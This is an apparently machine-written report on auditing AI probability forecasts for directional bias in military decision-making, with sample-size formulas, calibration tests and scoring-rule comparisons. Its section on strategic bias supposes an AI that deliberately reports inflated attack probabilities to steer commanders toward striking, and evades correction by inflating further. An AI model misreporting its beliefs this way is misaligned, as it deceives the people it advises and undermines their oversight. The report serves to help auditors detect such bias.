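# Detecting systematic bias in an AI's probabilistic forecasts from sparse outcomes

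## What a directional bias is and how an audit looks for it

A probability forecast gives the chance, between 0 and 100%, that an event will happen, such as an enemy attack in the coming week. Commanders, doctors and airlines use such forecasts to decide whether to act before the outcome is known. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes the forecast, its errors can affect the decision. Errors in both directions partly cancel over many decisions, but a directional bias, in which the errors always go the same way, does not. A system that always slightly overestimates the danger of attack will push its users towards striking first. An auditor can look for such a bias by comparing the forecasts with what then happened, but detecting a small bias takes many events, and military commands see few.

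### AI advice in military headquarters

AI output already reaches commanders. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, connects NATO's command and control systems and runs AI models on their data. NATO (2026) announced that the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and it is accredited for the alliance's classified network. It has more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's Joint Force Command Norfolk, told Janes in March 2026 that the alliance was rolling the system out to improve understanding and decision making in all its operational headquarters. Croxton's (2026) *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis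 systems in the United States.

NATO's announcement mentions automated scripting and simulated enemy responses in an exercise, but not probabilities of real enemy action. Military staffs do, however, have a growing reason to ask AI for such probabilities. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the best specialised AI forecasters score 68.8 on ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting accuracy, and that the typical "superforecaster", a person with a proven record, scores 68.9. The comparison depends on a statistical adjustment because the people and the machines answered different questions.

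In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's error nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN that September, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo and the chatbot misidentified it. CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, which made it look like ordinary work. The report circulated in the military and claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked again at the underlying intelligence, according to the summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept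 of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

That report was false, and officials could expose the error by checking one claim about one ship. An audit cannot use a single check of this kind to expose a biased probability, such as a forecast of 13% where 10% would be right.

### What a forecast of 10% means

A forecaster's 10% forecasts are right if the event happens in about one in ten of all the cases given that forecast. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, gives the example that a predicted risk of 10% is correct if about 10% of such patients die.

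A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy, because it can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. Rhombus Power, a contractor, used generative AI to forecast for a US government client whether Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Four months before the invasion, it put the chance at 80%, according to Fortune (2024). The invasion would also have been unsurprising after a forecast of 60% or 95%, so it cannot show that 80% was the right number.

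As a running example, suppose the true chance p of an enemy attack in a given week is 10%, and the AI states a probability q of 13%. The "true chance" is how likely the attack is given the information available to the forecaster; a spy who had seen the enemy's orders would give a very different figure. A week without an attack has a probability of 90% under the true figure and 87% under the AI's, so it favours the true figure by a factor of about 1.03. An attack favours the AI's figure by a factor of 1.3. Evidence against the AI's figure therefore builds up in small steps over quiet weeks, and each attack sets it back.

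### Bias, noise and misplaced confidence

A directional bias is a consistent gap in one direction between the stated probability q and the true probability p. The gap is δ = q − p, which is +3 percentage points in the example. Nobody observes p, but an auditor can estimate δ by coding each week with an attack as 1 and each quiet week as 0, subtracting the outcome from the stated probability, and averaging the differences. Over many forecasts, the outcomes average close to p, so the mean signed error is close to δ.

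Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, applied this measure to three older language models on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three overstated the chance of a "yes": GPT-4o by 11.8 points, Claude Sonnet by 7.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14.0. The models' training data probably included some of the answers, which Spiro argues would, if anything, make the measured gaps too small. The smallest gap is more than twice the one in the running example.

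Errors other than directional bias can produce the same wrong probability on a given day. Noise raises forecasts as often as it lowers them. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, and an underconfident one gives probabilities too close to 50%. The table shows a three-point error of each kind.

| Kind of error | Stated for a 10% event | Stated for a 90% event | Average error |
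| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directional bias | 13% | 93% | +3 points |
| Overconfidence | 7% | 93% | 0 |
| Underconfidence | 13% | 87% | 0 |
| Noise | 7% or 13% | 87% or 93% | 0 |

The last column corresponds to what *Perioperative risk scores*, an article on medical prediction, calls calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average stated probability with the overall share of events that occurred. With equal numbers of both kinds of event, only the directional bias shows up in that column. A forecaster that always states 13% for a 10% event may have a directional bias or may be underconfident. An auditor who has only low-probability attack warnings cannot tell which, and also needs forecasts from the upper end of the scale.

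Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. It differs from discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. An AI that adds three percentage points to every forecast still ranks weeks in the same order of danger, so its discrimination can be excellent even though every forecast is too high.

Expected calibration error, the usual summary of miscalibration, averages the size of the gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies but ignores their sign. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) points out that a model with an error of 5 on this measure could be uniformly optimistic, uniformly pessimistic or neither. An auditor looking for directional bias therefore has to keep the sign. However, an AI that favours a strike might overstate the chance of attack and understate the chance of civilian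 deaths, and the two errors would cancel in a plain average of signed errors. The auditor should instead count an error as positive whenever it favours the strike, and should decide which direction that is for each question before the outcomes come in.

### Innocent and strategic bias

This kind of lean can arise unintentionally. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the probability of success in 60 short scenarios and, separately, for the probability of failure. They then scored how far each model's pairs of answers tilted towards success. Fourteen models tilted that way, by 4.2 to 16.6 points, and the other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tilted towards failure. The researchers also compared eleven models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers train a model that already predicts text to behave as an assistant. All five Qwen models shifted towards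 pessimism, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and all four Llama models shifted towards optimism, by 15.2 to 40.9 points.

These scenarios have no real outcomes, so the figures measure how much a model's own answers conflict, not δ. Some of the untrained versions also often failed to give a usable answer. Still, shifts of this size make an accidental lean of three points plausible. A lean may also come from human biases in the training text. In Spiro's data, the errors human forecasters made on Metaculus before ChatGPT's release varied across topics in much the same pattern as the models' errors (a correlation of 0.87), as one would expect if the models had absorbed those biases. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only five topics.

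Bias can also be strategic. Gneiting, a statistician, distinguishes in lecture slides between a forecaster's best assessment and the forecast it reports. An AI with an innocent bias mistakenly puts the chance at 13% and reports 13%. A strategic forecaster puts the chance at 10% but reports 13% because the higher number makes its preferred action more likely. Human forecasters do this too; Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future.

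An auditor cannot tell an innocent bias from a strategic one by outcomes alone. In either case, the forecasts are 13% and attacks come in 10% of weeks. The motive still matters for the remedy, because a commander can correct a stable, innocent bias by subtracting three percentage points, whereas a strategic forecaster that learns of the correction can add three more.

### Why three points can matter

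Suppose the commander strikes first whenever the chance of attack exceeds 12%. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple model of such choices. If the threshold is τ, striking when no attack would have come incurs a loss of τ, and failing to strike before a real attack incurs a loss of 1 − τ. When the chance of attack is p, the expected loss is τ(1 − p) from striking and (1 − τ)p from waiting, so striking has the lower expected loss exactly when p is greater than τ. A commander with a threshold of 12% therefore in effect judges a missed attack to be about seven times as bad as a needless strike (0.88 against 0.12).

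In the running example, striking has an expected loss of 0.12 × 0.90 = 0.108 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.88 × 0.10 = 0.088, so the commander should wait. But the AI states 13%, so the commander strikes, which adds 0.020 to the expected loss, or one sixth of the loss from a needless strike. This is small because the two choices are nearly equal close to the threshold, by the commander's own standard. But the mistake recurs whenever the situation does, always in the direction of striking, and in nine cases out of ten the enemy was not going to attack.

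The same bias does not change the decision when the true chance is well away from the threshold. If the true chance is 4%, the AI states 7% and the commander still waits. If it is 40%, the AI states 43% and the commander would act on either number. The three-point bias reverses the decision only when the true chance is above 9% and no higher than 12%.

Rossellini and colleagues build a measure of calibration, the Cutoff Calibration Error, on this fact. For every possible range of stated probabilities, they multiply the average signed gap between outcome and forecast by the share of forecasts in that range. The error is the largest result in absolute value. They prove that a user who takes the forecasts at face value loses at most twice this error, compared with the best rule that still acts on higher forecasts rather than lower ones. If every forecast is 13% for a 10% chance, the error is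 0.03 and the loss is at most 0.06; the actual loss, as above, is 0.02.

The measure addresses a practical difficulty. Auditors want a measure that they can estimate from finite data and that guarantees good decisions when it is small, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that these two demands usually conflict. Expected calibration error guarantees good decisions when it is small, but auditors can't estimate it from finite data when forecasts can take any value on the scale. Neither measure can show a commander whether 12% was the right threshold. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, on diagnosing appendicitis, warns against confusing calibration with the choice of a cut-off or with the consequences of acting on it.

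### Scores and tests

Besides comparing frequencies, an auditor can grade each forecast with a proper scoring rule, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define as one that gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports its true belief. A penalty equal to the distance between the forecast and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, is not proper. A forecaster that believes a danger has a 10% chance expects a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10% but only 0.10 for reporting 0%, so it expects a better score for denying the danger. Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, which is proper because the forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when it reports 10%. The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. Neither rule guarantees honesty from a forecaster that gives more weight to the commander's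 decision than to its score.

A calibration test starts from the null hypothesis that the AI is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 13% chance happen 13% of the time. The auditor counts the attacks and raises an alarm if there are too few for that hypothesis to be plausible. Over a hundred weeks, the expected count is 13 attacks if the AI's figure is right and 10 if the true chance is 10%, but luck alone typically moves the count by about three in either direction. The auditor may therefore flag a calibrated forecaster as biased, which is a false alarm, or fail to detect a biased one. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a bias of a given size.

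This report uses a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80% throughout. An audit therefore wrongly flags one in twenty calibrated forecasters and misses one in five biased ones. In a one-sided test, the auditor names the suspected direction of bias in advance and tests only for that. This requires fewer outcomes than testing for both directions, but it cannot detect a bias the other way.

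When a test has low power, finding no bias may be very weak evidence that none exists. Spiro used the same convention to test whether human forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions had drifted towards the models' opinions after ChatGPT appeared, and found no significant drift beyond what the facts explained. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would have been enough, but the study's standard error implies about 1,300. Detecting the three-point bias in the running example would take roughly 700 independent outcomes, far more than military forecasting normally supplies.

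## How many outcomes a calibration test needs

The estimate of roughly 700 outcomes comes from comparing how far the number of attacks falls short of the forecast because of bias with how much that number varies by chance. In a short record, the chance variation is much larger. In the running example, the AI states 13% every week while the true chance of an attack is 10%.

### From 20 weeks to 100

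The auditor suspects that the AI overstates the danger, so only a low number of attacks counts as evidence against its forecast. If the AI's figure of 13% is right, each week has a 0.87 probability of passing without an attack, and the probability of no attacks in 20 weeks is 0.87²⁰, or 6.2%. That is above the 5% false-alarm rate, so 20 weeks are too few to reject the AI's figure, even if no attacks occur.

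If the AI's forecasts are right, the probability of seeing no attacks is 5.4% over 21 weeks and 4.7% over 22 weeks. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 22 weeks to show bias, and can show it in 22 only if there are no attacks at all. If the true chance of an attack is 10% a week, the probability of 22 weeks without one is 0.9²², or about 10%, so the test has a power of only about 10% to detect this bias.

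After 100 weeks, the auditor can raise the alarm if there have been seven attacks or fewer. If the 13% forecast is right, a count that low has a 4.3% chance of occurring. Raising the alarm at eight or fewer would increase the false alarm rate to 8.4%, which is too high. If the true chance is 10%, the count is seven or fewer only about 21% of the time, so nearly 80% of biased forecasters would pass, compared with 96% of calibrated ones. A pass is therefore only 1.2 times as likely from a calibrated AI as from a biased one, which makes it very weak evidence of calibration.

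### The sample-size formula

Factories face the same problem when they check whether the share of defective parts has changed. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), derives the number of parts to inspect by replacing the exact distribution of the count of defective parts with a normal (bell) curve. The one-sided version for forecasts takes four steps.

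1. If the stated probability q is right, the number of events in n outcomes averages nq. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far luck moves it, is √(nq(1 − q)).
2. Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average. The auditor therefore raises the alarm when the count is below nq − 1.645√(nq(1 − q)).
3. If the true chance is p, the count averages np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For 80% power, the alarm line has to lie 0.842 standard deviations above np, because 80% of a bell curve lies below that point.
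4. Setting the two expressions for the alarm line equal gives nδ = √n × [1.645√(q(1 − q)) + 0.842√(p(1 − p))], where δ = q − p. Dividing by √n, squaring and solving for n gives the formula:

n = [1.645√(q(1 − q)) + 0.842√(p(1 − p))]² / δ²

In the running example, √(0.13 × 0.87) is 0.336 and √(0.10 × 0.90) is 0.300. The bracket is 1.645 × 0.336 + 0.842 × 0.300 = 0.806, its square is 0.649, and dividing by 0.03² gives about 720 forecasts. At one forecast a week, that is almost fourteen years. The expected number of attacks over that time is about 94 at the AI's figure and 72 at the true chance, and the auditor raises the alarm if there are 78 or fewer.

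The left-hand side in step 4 shows why small biases take so many outcomes to detect. The expected shortfall, nδ, grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, but the variation due to luck grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 weeks the expected shortfall is 3 attacks, and luck typically moves the count by 3.4. After 400 weeks the shortfall is 12, and luck typically moves the count by 6.7. Four times as many outcomes only double the ratio of the shortfall to the variation from luck. Halving the bias halves the shortfall, so the auditor needs about four times as many outcomes to restore the ratio.

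The table gives the number of outcomes needed for other combinations. In every case the AI overstates the chance.

| True chance p | Bias of 1 point | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3,300 | 440 | 180 | 60 |
| 10% | 5,900 | 720 | 280 | 80 |
| 20% | 10,100 | 1,180 | 440 | 120 |
| 50% | 15,500 | 1,710 | 610 | 150 |

Rare events need fewer outcomes in this table only because three points is a large error on a small probability. Forecasting 8% for a 5% chance overstates the danger by more than half. In the running example, the AI inflates the chance by 30% of its value. If it inflated a 1% chance by the same proportion, to 1.3%, the auditor would need about 8,100 outcomes. For a given proportional error, the rarest events need the most outcomes, and they are often the ones that matter most to a commander.

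The number of outcomes needed also depends somewhat on the direction of the error. Detecting the bias takes about 670 outcomes if the AI states 10% when the truth is 13%, and about 500 if it states 93% when the truth is 90%. An auditor who wants to catch a bias in either direction has to replace 1.645 with 1.96, which raises the requirement in the running example from 720 to about 920.

All these numbers are best cases, because they are calculated for independent outcomes and an auditor who tests once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Attacks that come in waves provide less information than the same number of independent attacks.

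### The smallest bias a record can reveal

The auditor rarely chooses n, because the record's length is already fixed. Solving the same formula for δ at that n gives the minimum detectable bias, which is the smallest overstatement that the test finds with 80% power.

| Resolved outcomes | Minimum detectable bias at p = 10% | At p = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 23 points | 25 points |
| 50 | 13 | 17 |
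| 100 | 9.0 | 12 |
| 200 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

With 100 outcomes, an auditor could reliably detect that an AI overstates a 10% risk only if the AI put it at 19% or more. A quicker formula for the smallest detectable gap, 2.49 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 7.5 percentage points at 100 outcomes and 2.4 at 1,000. It assumes that chance variation is the same under the true and stated probabilities, so it slightly underestimates the gap needed to detect overstated small risks. This error shrinks as n grows.

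An auditor who reports "no bias found" should report this number alongside it. A pass on 100 forecasts rules out gross exaggeration but not the three-point bias in the running example. Spiro measured biases of 7 to 14 points, and about 300 independent outcomes would be enough to detect the smallest of these, even at a true chance near 50%.

### Events that never happen

For some dangers, such as a nuclear strike, the record may contain no events. If the probability of an event in each period is p, the probability of n periods without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* applies it to a vibration test in which 300 units all pass, which gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is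 below 1%.

If an AI puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a month, an auditor needs 299 months without one, or about 25 years, to reject the figure as too high. A single catastrophe in that time would end the test. If the true chance is 0.5% a month, half the AI's figure, the probability of 299 months without a catastrophe is still only 22%.

A record with no catastrophes also can't show that a forecast was too low, only that it was too high. An AI that gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance when 1% is right will probably have a record with no visible errors for years.

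### Forecasts that vary from week to week

A real forecaster does not state 13% every time. Calibration-in-the-large handles varying forecasts by adding up the signed errors and dividing by the luck that the forecasts themselves imply:

z = Σ(q − y) / √Σq(1 − q)

Here y is the outcome, coded 1 or 0, and the sums run over all forecasts. If the forecaster is calibrated, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.645 is evidence of overstatement at the 5% level. When every q is the same, this is the test on the number of attacks. The sign of z distinguishes overstatement from understatement, which makes this the natural test for a directional bias.

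Its weakness is that errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024) fitted a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack to only 500 patients and checked it on 23,034 others. The average predicted risk was within 0.1 percentage points of the observed rate, and the test detected no miscalibration (p = 0.49). But among patients with a predicted risk above 23%, the model overstated the risk by 8.6 points on average, and slight understatement among the many lower-risk patients offset this. A commander acts on the high forecasts, so an AI could exaggerate the risks that affect decisions and still pass a test of the average.

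Sadatsafavi and Petkau propose a "bridge" test that also checks for such patterns. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest, keeps a running total of the errors, and measures how far the total departs from a straight line between its start and end. The heart-attack model failed this test (p < 0.001).

### Tests that lose the sign

Spiegelhalter's z tests whether the Brier score differs from the score that the forecasts imply. Its formula is nearly the same as the one above, but it multiplies each error by 1 − 2q. This weight is positive for forecasts below 50%, zero at 50% and negative above, so a uniform directional bias raises the total at one end of the scale and lowers it at the other.

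Suppose the AI makes 360 forecasts of 13% for events with a true chance of 10%, and 360 forecasts of 93% for events with a true chance of 90%. The expected z is 2.7 in the calibration-in-the-large test, which the auditor would usually notice. It is about 0.2 in Spiegelhalter's test, which is indistinguishable from luck. Spiegelhalter's test is good at finding overconfidence and underconfidence, which calibration-in-the-large misses. If all the forecasts are near 13%, the two tests are equivalent.

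The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, long the standard in medicine, divides the forecasts into groups, usually ten, and compares the expected and observed number of events in each. It then squares the differences, which removes their sign, and adds them up. Sadatsafavi and Petkau repeat the long-standing criticisms that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of groups and doesn't show the direction of the error.

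The Hosmer–Lemeshow test also has less power to detect a bias in one direction than a one-sided test on the average forecast. It allows for gaps of any size and sign in ten separate groups, so it needs a larger test statistic to reach significance. Suppose the forecasts vary slightly around 13% and all have the same three-point bias. With 720 outcomes, the one-sided test has 80% power and Hosmer–Lemeshow has about 33%. Hosmer–Lemeshow would need about 1,900 outcomes to reach 80%.

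Expected calibration error also ignores the sign of the gap and uses similar groups, usually called bins. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2024) weights the gap in each bin by its number of forecasts. Because every gap counts as positive, even a perfectly calibrated AI will usually show some error by chance. If it states 13% for 100 weeks, the absolute gap averages about 2.7 points, compared with about 3.5 for the biased AI of the running example, so the two are hard to tell apart.

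The hockey forecasts that Guthrie and Franck examined show the same effect. FiveThirtyEight gave probabilities for all 868 games of the 2020–21 National Hockey League season, and the forecasts' expected calibration error was 5.2 points, which is larger than the bias in the running example. But luck alone would produce about 4 points with ten bins of about 87 games each, and Guthrie and Franck's own method gave a 99% probability that the forecasts were calibrated.

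Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, argue that the measure can rank competing models but is little help in judging whether a single model is good enough, and that it can change greatly with the number of bins. In one of their experiments, two methods of correcting an image classifier reached the same error of 2.0 points on 2,000 images, but a formal test rejected only the one that had handled cats and dogs badly (p = 0.002).

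### Recalibration on the log-odds scale

The formal test that Vennos and colleagues used belongs to a family that estimates the shape of the error. Logistic recalibration first converts each probability to log-odds, the logarithm of q/(1 − q), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. It then fits a straight line:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the forecast

A calibrated forecaster has a = 0 and b = 1. The intercept a shifts every forecast in the same direction, so a negative value means the forecaster overstates the chance. Forecasts are underconfident if the slope b is above 1 and overconfident if it is below 1. In the running example, with b held at 1, the intercept is −0.30. The same shift would turn a forecast of 50% into a true chance of 43%, but the gap in percentage points varies with the forecast because the shift is constant in log-odds.

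A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the outcomes are under the fitted line and under perfect calibration. It tests a and b together, so its p-value doesn't indicate the direction of any bias, and the auditor has to read that from the estimates. But when b is free to vary, a describes only the shift at a forecast of 50%, which may be far from any forecast the AI has made. An auditor looking for directional bias should therefore fix b at 1 first and estimate a alone. Testing both raises the number of outcomes needed in the running example to about 1,100.

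| Test | What it measures | Sign of the bias | Outcomes needed when forecasts are near 13% and δ is 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration-in-the-large | Average signed error | Kept | 720 |
| Spiegelhalter's z | Brier score against the score the forecasts imply | Lost in mixed forecasts | 720, but far more if high forecasts are mixed in |
| Likelihood-ratio test of a and b | Shift and stretch in log-odds | Kept in the estimates, lost in the p-value | 1,100 |
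| Hosmer–Lemeshow, ten groups | Squared errors by group | Lost | 1,900 |
| Expected calibration error | Absolute errors by bin | Lost | Not a test; has no fixed threshold |

The ranking depends on the bias being uniform. If the AI exaggerates only its high forecasts, as the heart-attack model did, calibration-in-the-large may need far more outcomes than the other methods, or may never detect the error. A sensible auditor would specify calibration-in-the-large in advance as the main test, with each error given a sign according to the action it favours, and use the other methods to describe the kind of error found.

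### What simulations add

The normal curve approximates the exact distribution poorly when events are few. Sadatsafavi and Petkau simulated calibrated forecasters 10,000 times per setting to see when their tests' p-values were reliable. In small samples, the tests wrongly flagged forecasters as miscalibrated less often than the intended 5% of the time. The false alarm rate came within a tenth of that rate once the sum of q(1 − q) over all forecasts reached about 30, a threshold they call subjective. In their simulations, this corresponded to 40 events when the average chance was 16%, and to 72 events when it was 50%.

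In the running example, each week adds 0.113 to the sum, so the auditor reaches 30 after about 265 weeks. The rule concerns only the false-alarm rate, and the test's power at that point is only about 42%. An auditor with a shorter record can still test the AI by calculating exact probabilities, as in the calculations above for 20 and 100 weeks.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau also compared the power of several tests at 100, 250 and 1,000 outcomes. When the error was a shift and stretch in log-odds, the likelihood-ratio test had the most power, as theory predicts. When the error followed a curve instead, that test could have low power, and the bridge test was more reliable. But testing for many kinds of error reduces power against any one of them, so the bridge test lost its advantage over its simpler predecessor when the error was a pure shift, with no pattern for part of the test to detect.

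Delong and Wüthrich (2025), in *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates*, simulated the number of insurance claims that drivers make in a year, with expected values between 0.02 and 0.25. They moved each estimate 10% of the way towards the average. Even with 50,000 drivers, a likelihood-ratio test detected this error only about 60% of the time. When they moved the estimates 30% of the way, the test detected the error reliably in samples of more than 10,000.

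The error in the simulation was typically about a third of a percentage point, so the result does not mean that a three-point bias needs 50,000 outcomes. The error also had no consistent direction, since low estimates went up and high ones went down, so calibration-in-the-large would have missed it at any sample size. A directional bias of the same size would need about 35,000 outcomes by the formula above, which is in line with the simulation. The result does show that the requirement grows quickly once the error falls below a percentage point, and this matters even in an industry that has tens of thousands of outcomes a year.

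Guthrie and Franck took a Bayesian approach, which replaces the p-value with the probability that a forecaster is calibrated. One of their simulated forecasters doubled the odds of every event, so it forecast 18% when the true probability was 10%. As they increased the sample from 30 to 5,000 forecasts, the probability that this forecaster was calibrated fell, which is the correct result for a biased forecaster.

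Their Bayesian method needs more outcomes to detect a smaller bias. It starts from even odds and penalises the "uncalibrated" explanation for having two adjustable numbers, and the penalty grows with the sample. By their formula, 720 forecasts near 13% with exactly 72 attacks would still give a probability of about 97% that the forecaster is calibrated, although the one-sided test would reject calibration on the same record. Both results are valid. The Bayesian calculation compares calibration with every possible shift and stretch, most of them much larger than three points, and a small bias resembles calibration more than it resembles those. An auditor who expects a small bias in a known direction should build that expectation into the alternative hypothesis.

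### Small and large samples of real forecasts

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, supply more real forecasts than any headquarters can. A contract's price serves as the stated probability.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, tested 178 resolved contracts on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, for the favourite–longshot bias, in which traders pay too much for unlikely outcomes. Researchers have documented this bias for decades. Among the 160 contracts priced at 55% or below, the prices implied 60 events and 50 happened. That is an average overstatement of about 6 points, twice the bias in the running example, and the two-sided p-value was 0.087. Zhang and Zhao conclude that the sample is consistent with the known bias but too small to establish it.

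Under the one-sided convention used here, the same result would have narrowly passed the 5% threshold if the auditor had named the direction and the price range beforehand. A verdict that depends on such a choice is fragile. The sample had 80% power only against a bias of about 9 points.

Zhang and Zhao also describe the error of treating a large gap in one bin as evidence of exaggeration. Among contracts priced from 20 to 30%, only 12% paid out, against an average price of 25%. This was the largest gap among ten bins. In a perfectly calibrated market, at least one of ten bins would show an overstatement this large, relative to the variation expected by chance in that bin, more than a third of the time. In five of the ten bins, contracts paid out more often than their prices implied.

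About 12,400 markets give a much more precise estimate of bias. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied Manifold, where people trade with play money and often open markets about their own goals, such as finishing a thesis by Friday. In 6,150 markets about personal goals, the final price overstated the chance of a "yes" by 4.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. In 6,272 markets about outside events, it overstated the chance by 0.9 points.

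The difference between the two groups was 3.5 points, with a standard error of 0.6, so chance is a very poor explanation. With only 178 markets of each kind, the standard error would have been about 3.5 points, as large as the difference. The large sample also allowed finer comparisons. The difference was still 2.2 points between markets at the same price level with similar trading, and 1.9 points between markets opened by the same person.

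This is the kind of directional bias that matters for an audit, because the error depends on what somebody wants. Markets that named an unwelcome outcome, such as falling ill, were not overpriced. At a price of 50%, where the bias matters most, the recalibration method gives a success rate of 39% for people's own goals and 47% for outside events.

Still larger collections raise a different difficulty, because calibration can vary by subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Polymarket and its regulated American competitor, Kalshi. On Kalshi, sports and cryptocurrency prices had an expected calibration error below one point, while political prices had an error of 11.7 points because they stayed too close to 50%. The slope b for political contracts between two days and a month before the event was 1.83, so a price of 70% corresponded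 to a true chance of about 83%.

By the same calculation, a political price of 13% would correspond to a true chance of about 3%. An auditor who saw only the low prices could mistake this underconfidence for a ten-point directional bias. The number of trades also overstates the amount of evidence, because trades on the same event share an outcome. Accounting for this made Le's standard errors about 50 times as large as they would be if the trades were treated as independent.

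*The knowability of the future* pools about one million resolved contracts from four platforms and finds that prices match frequencies closely, "despite systematic biases". A million independent outcomes at a true chance of 10% would be enough to detect an average bias of less than a tenth of a percentage point. But forecasts can be well calibrated across twelve subject areas combined and still be poorly calibrated in one of them, as Le's figures for politics show. An AI's record on sport, weather and share prices, however long, therefore cannot replace outcomes for the kind of question the commander asks.

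## How many outcomes a scoring rule needs

The best-known public contests between AI forecasters rank them by average score under a proper scoring rule. Unlike the average signed error, this score gets worse with every kind of error, including noise and overconfidence. But a three-point directional bias barely changes it, so an auditor who relies on scores needs at least three times as many outcomes as with the calibration test, and about 500 times as many in the worst case.

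### What three points cost under the Brier score

The Brier score for a single forecast is (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Some tournaments report twice this number. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, works out the average penalty when the true chance is p:

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term does not depend on the forecast. It remains in the expected score of even a forecaster who knows the event's true probability, because the outcome is still uncertain. The second term is zero only when q equals p, which is why the rule is proper.

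A bias raises the average score by exactly the second term, δ². In the running example, a perfect forecaster averages 0.0900 and the AI averages 0.0909, a difference of 0.0009. The AI scores 0.0169 in a week without an attack and 0.7569 in a week with one. The standard deviation of a single week's score is 0.222, almost 250 times the increase caused by the bias.

Changes in the first term can also affect the score more than the bias does. If the true chance of attack rose from 10% to 11%, a perfect forecaster's expected score would worsen by 0.0079, nearly nine times as much as the bias worsens it. An auditor therefore learns very little about bias from an AI scoring worse this year than last, or worse than another AI did on different questions.

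### Three tests on the same record

Suppose the auditor somehow knows that a perfect forecaster would average 0.0900, and tests whether the AI's average is higher. At the usual false-alarm rate and power, the expected difference has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. This gives

n = 2.487² × (standard deviation)² / (average difference)²

With a standard deviation of 0.222 and a difference of 0.0009, n is about 376,000 outcomes, or about 7,200 years of forecasts at one a week. Halving the bias multiplies n by about sixteen, because the difference is the square of the bias and n is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

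The auditor needs far fewer outcomes when comparing two forecasters over the same weeks, because the same surprises affect both scores. If the second forecaster is truthful and states 10%, the AI's penalty is 0.0069 higher than the truthful forecaster's in a quiet week and 0.0531 lower in a week with an attack. The average difference is still 0.0009, but its standard deviation is only 0.018. By the same formula, the auditor now needs about 2,500 outcomes, or 47 years.

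In general, the standard deviation of the difference is 2δ√(p(1 − p)), which is never more than δ. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses this upper bound for a quick check that does not require the true probabilities. If two forecasters typically differ by 10 points over 100 questions, their average scores must differ by more than 0.02 before luck is an implausible explanation. Forecasters who differ by three points would need a gap of 0.006, but the bias produces an expected gap of only 0.0009.

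The calibration test needs only about 720 outcomes from the same record because it has a different null hypothesis. The paired comparison's null hypothesis is that the two forecasters are equally accurate. Their Brier scores are equal if attacks occur in 11.5% of weeks, halfway between the two forecasts, so the auditor is in effect testing whether attacks are rarer than 11.5%. In the calibration test, the auditor tests whether they are rarer than 13%. The true rate of 10% is 1.5 points below the first benchmark and 3 points below the second, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many outcomes.

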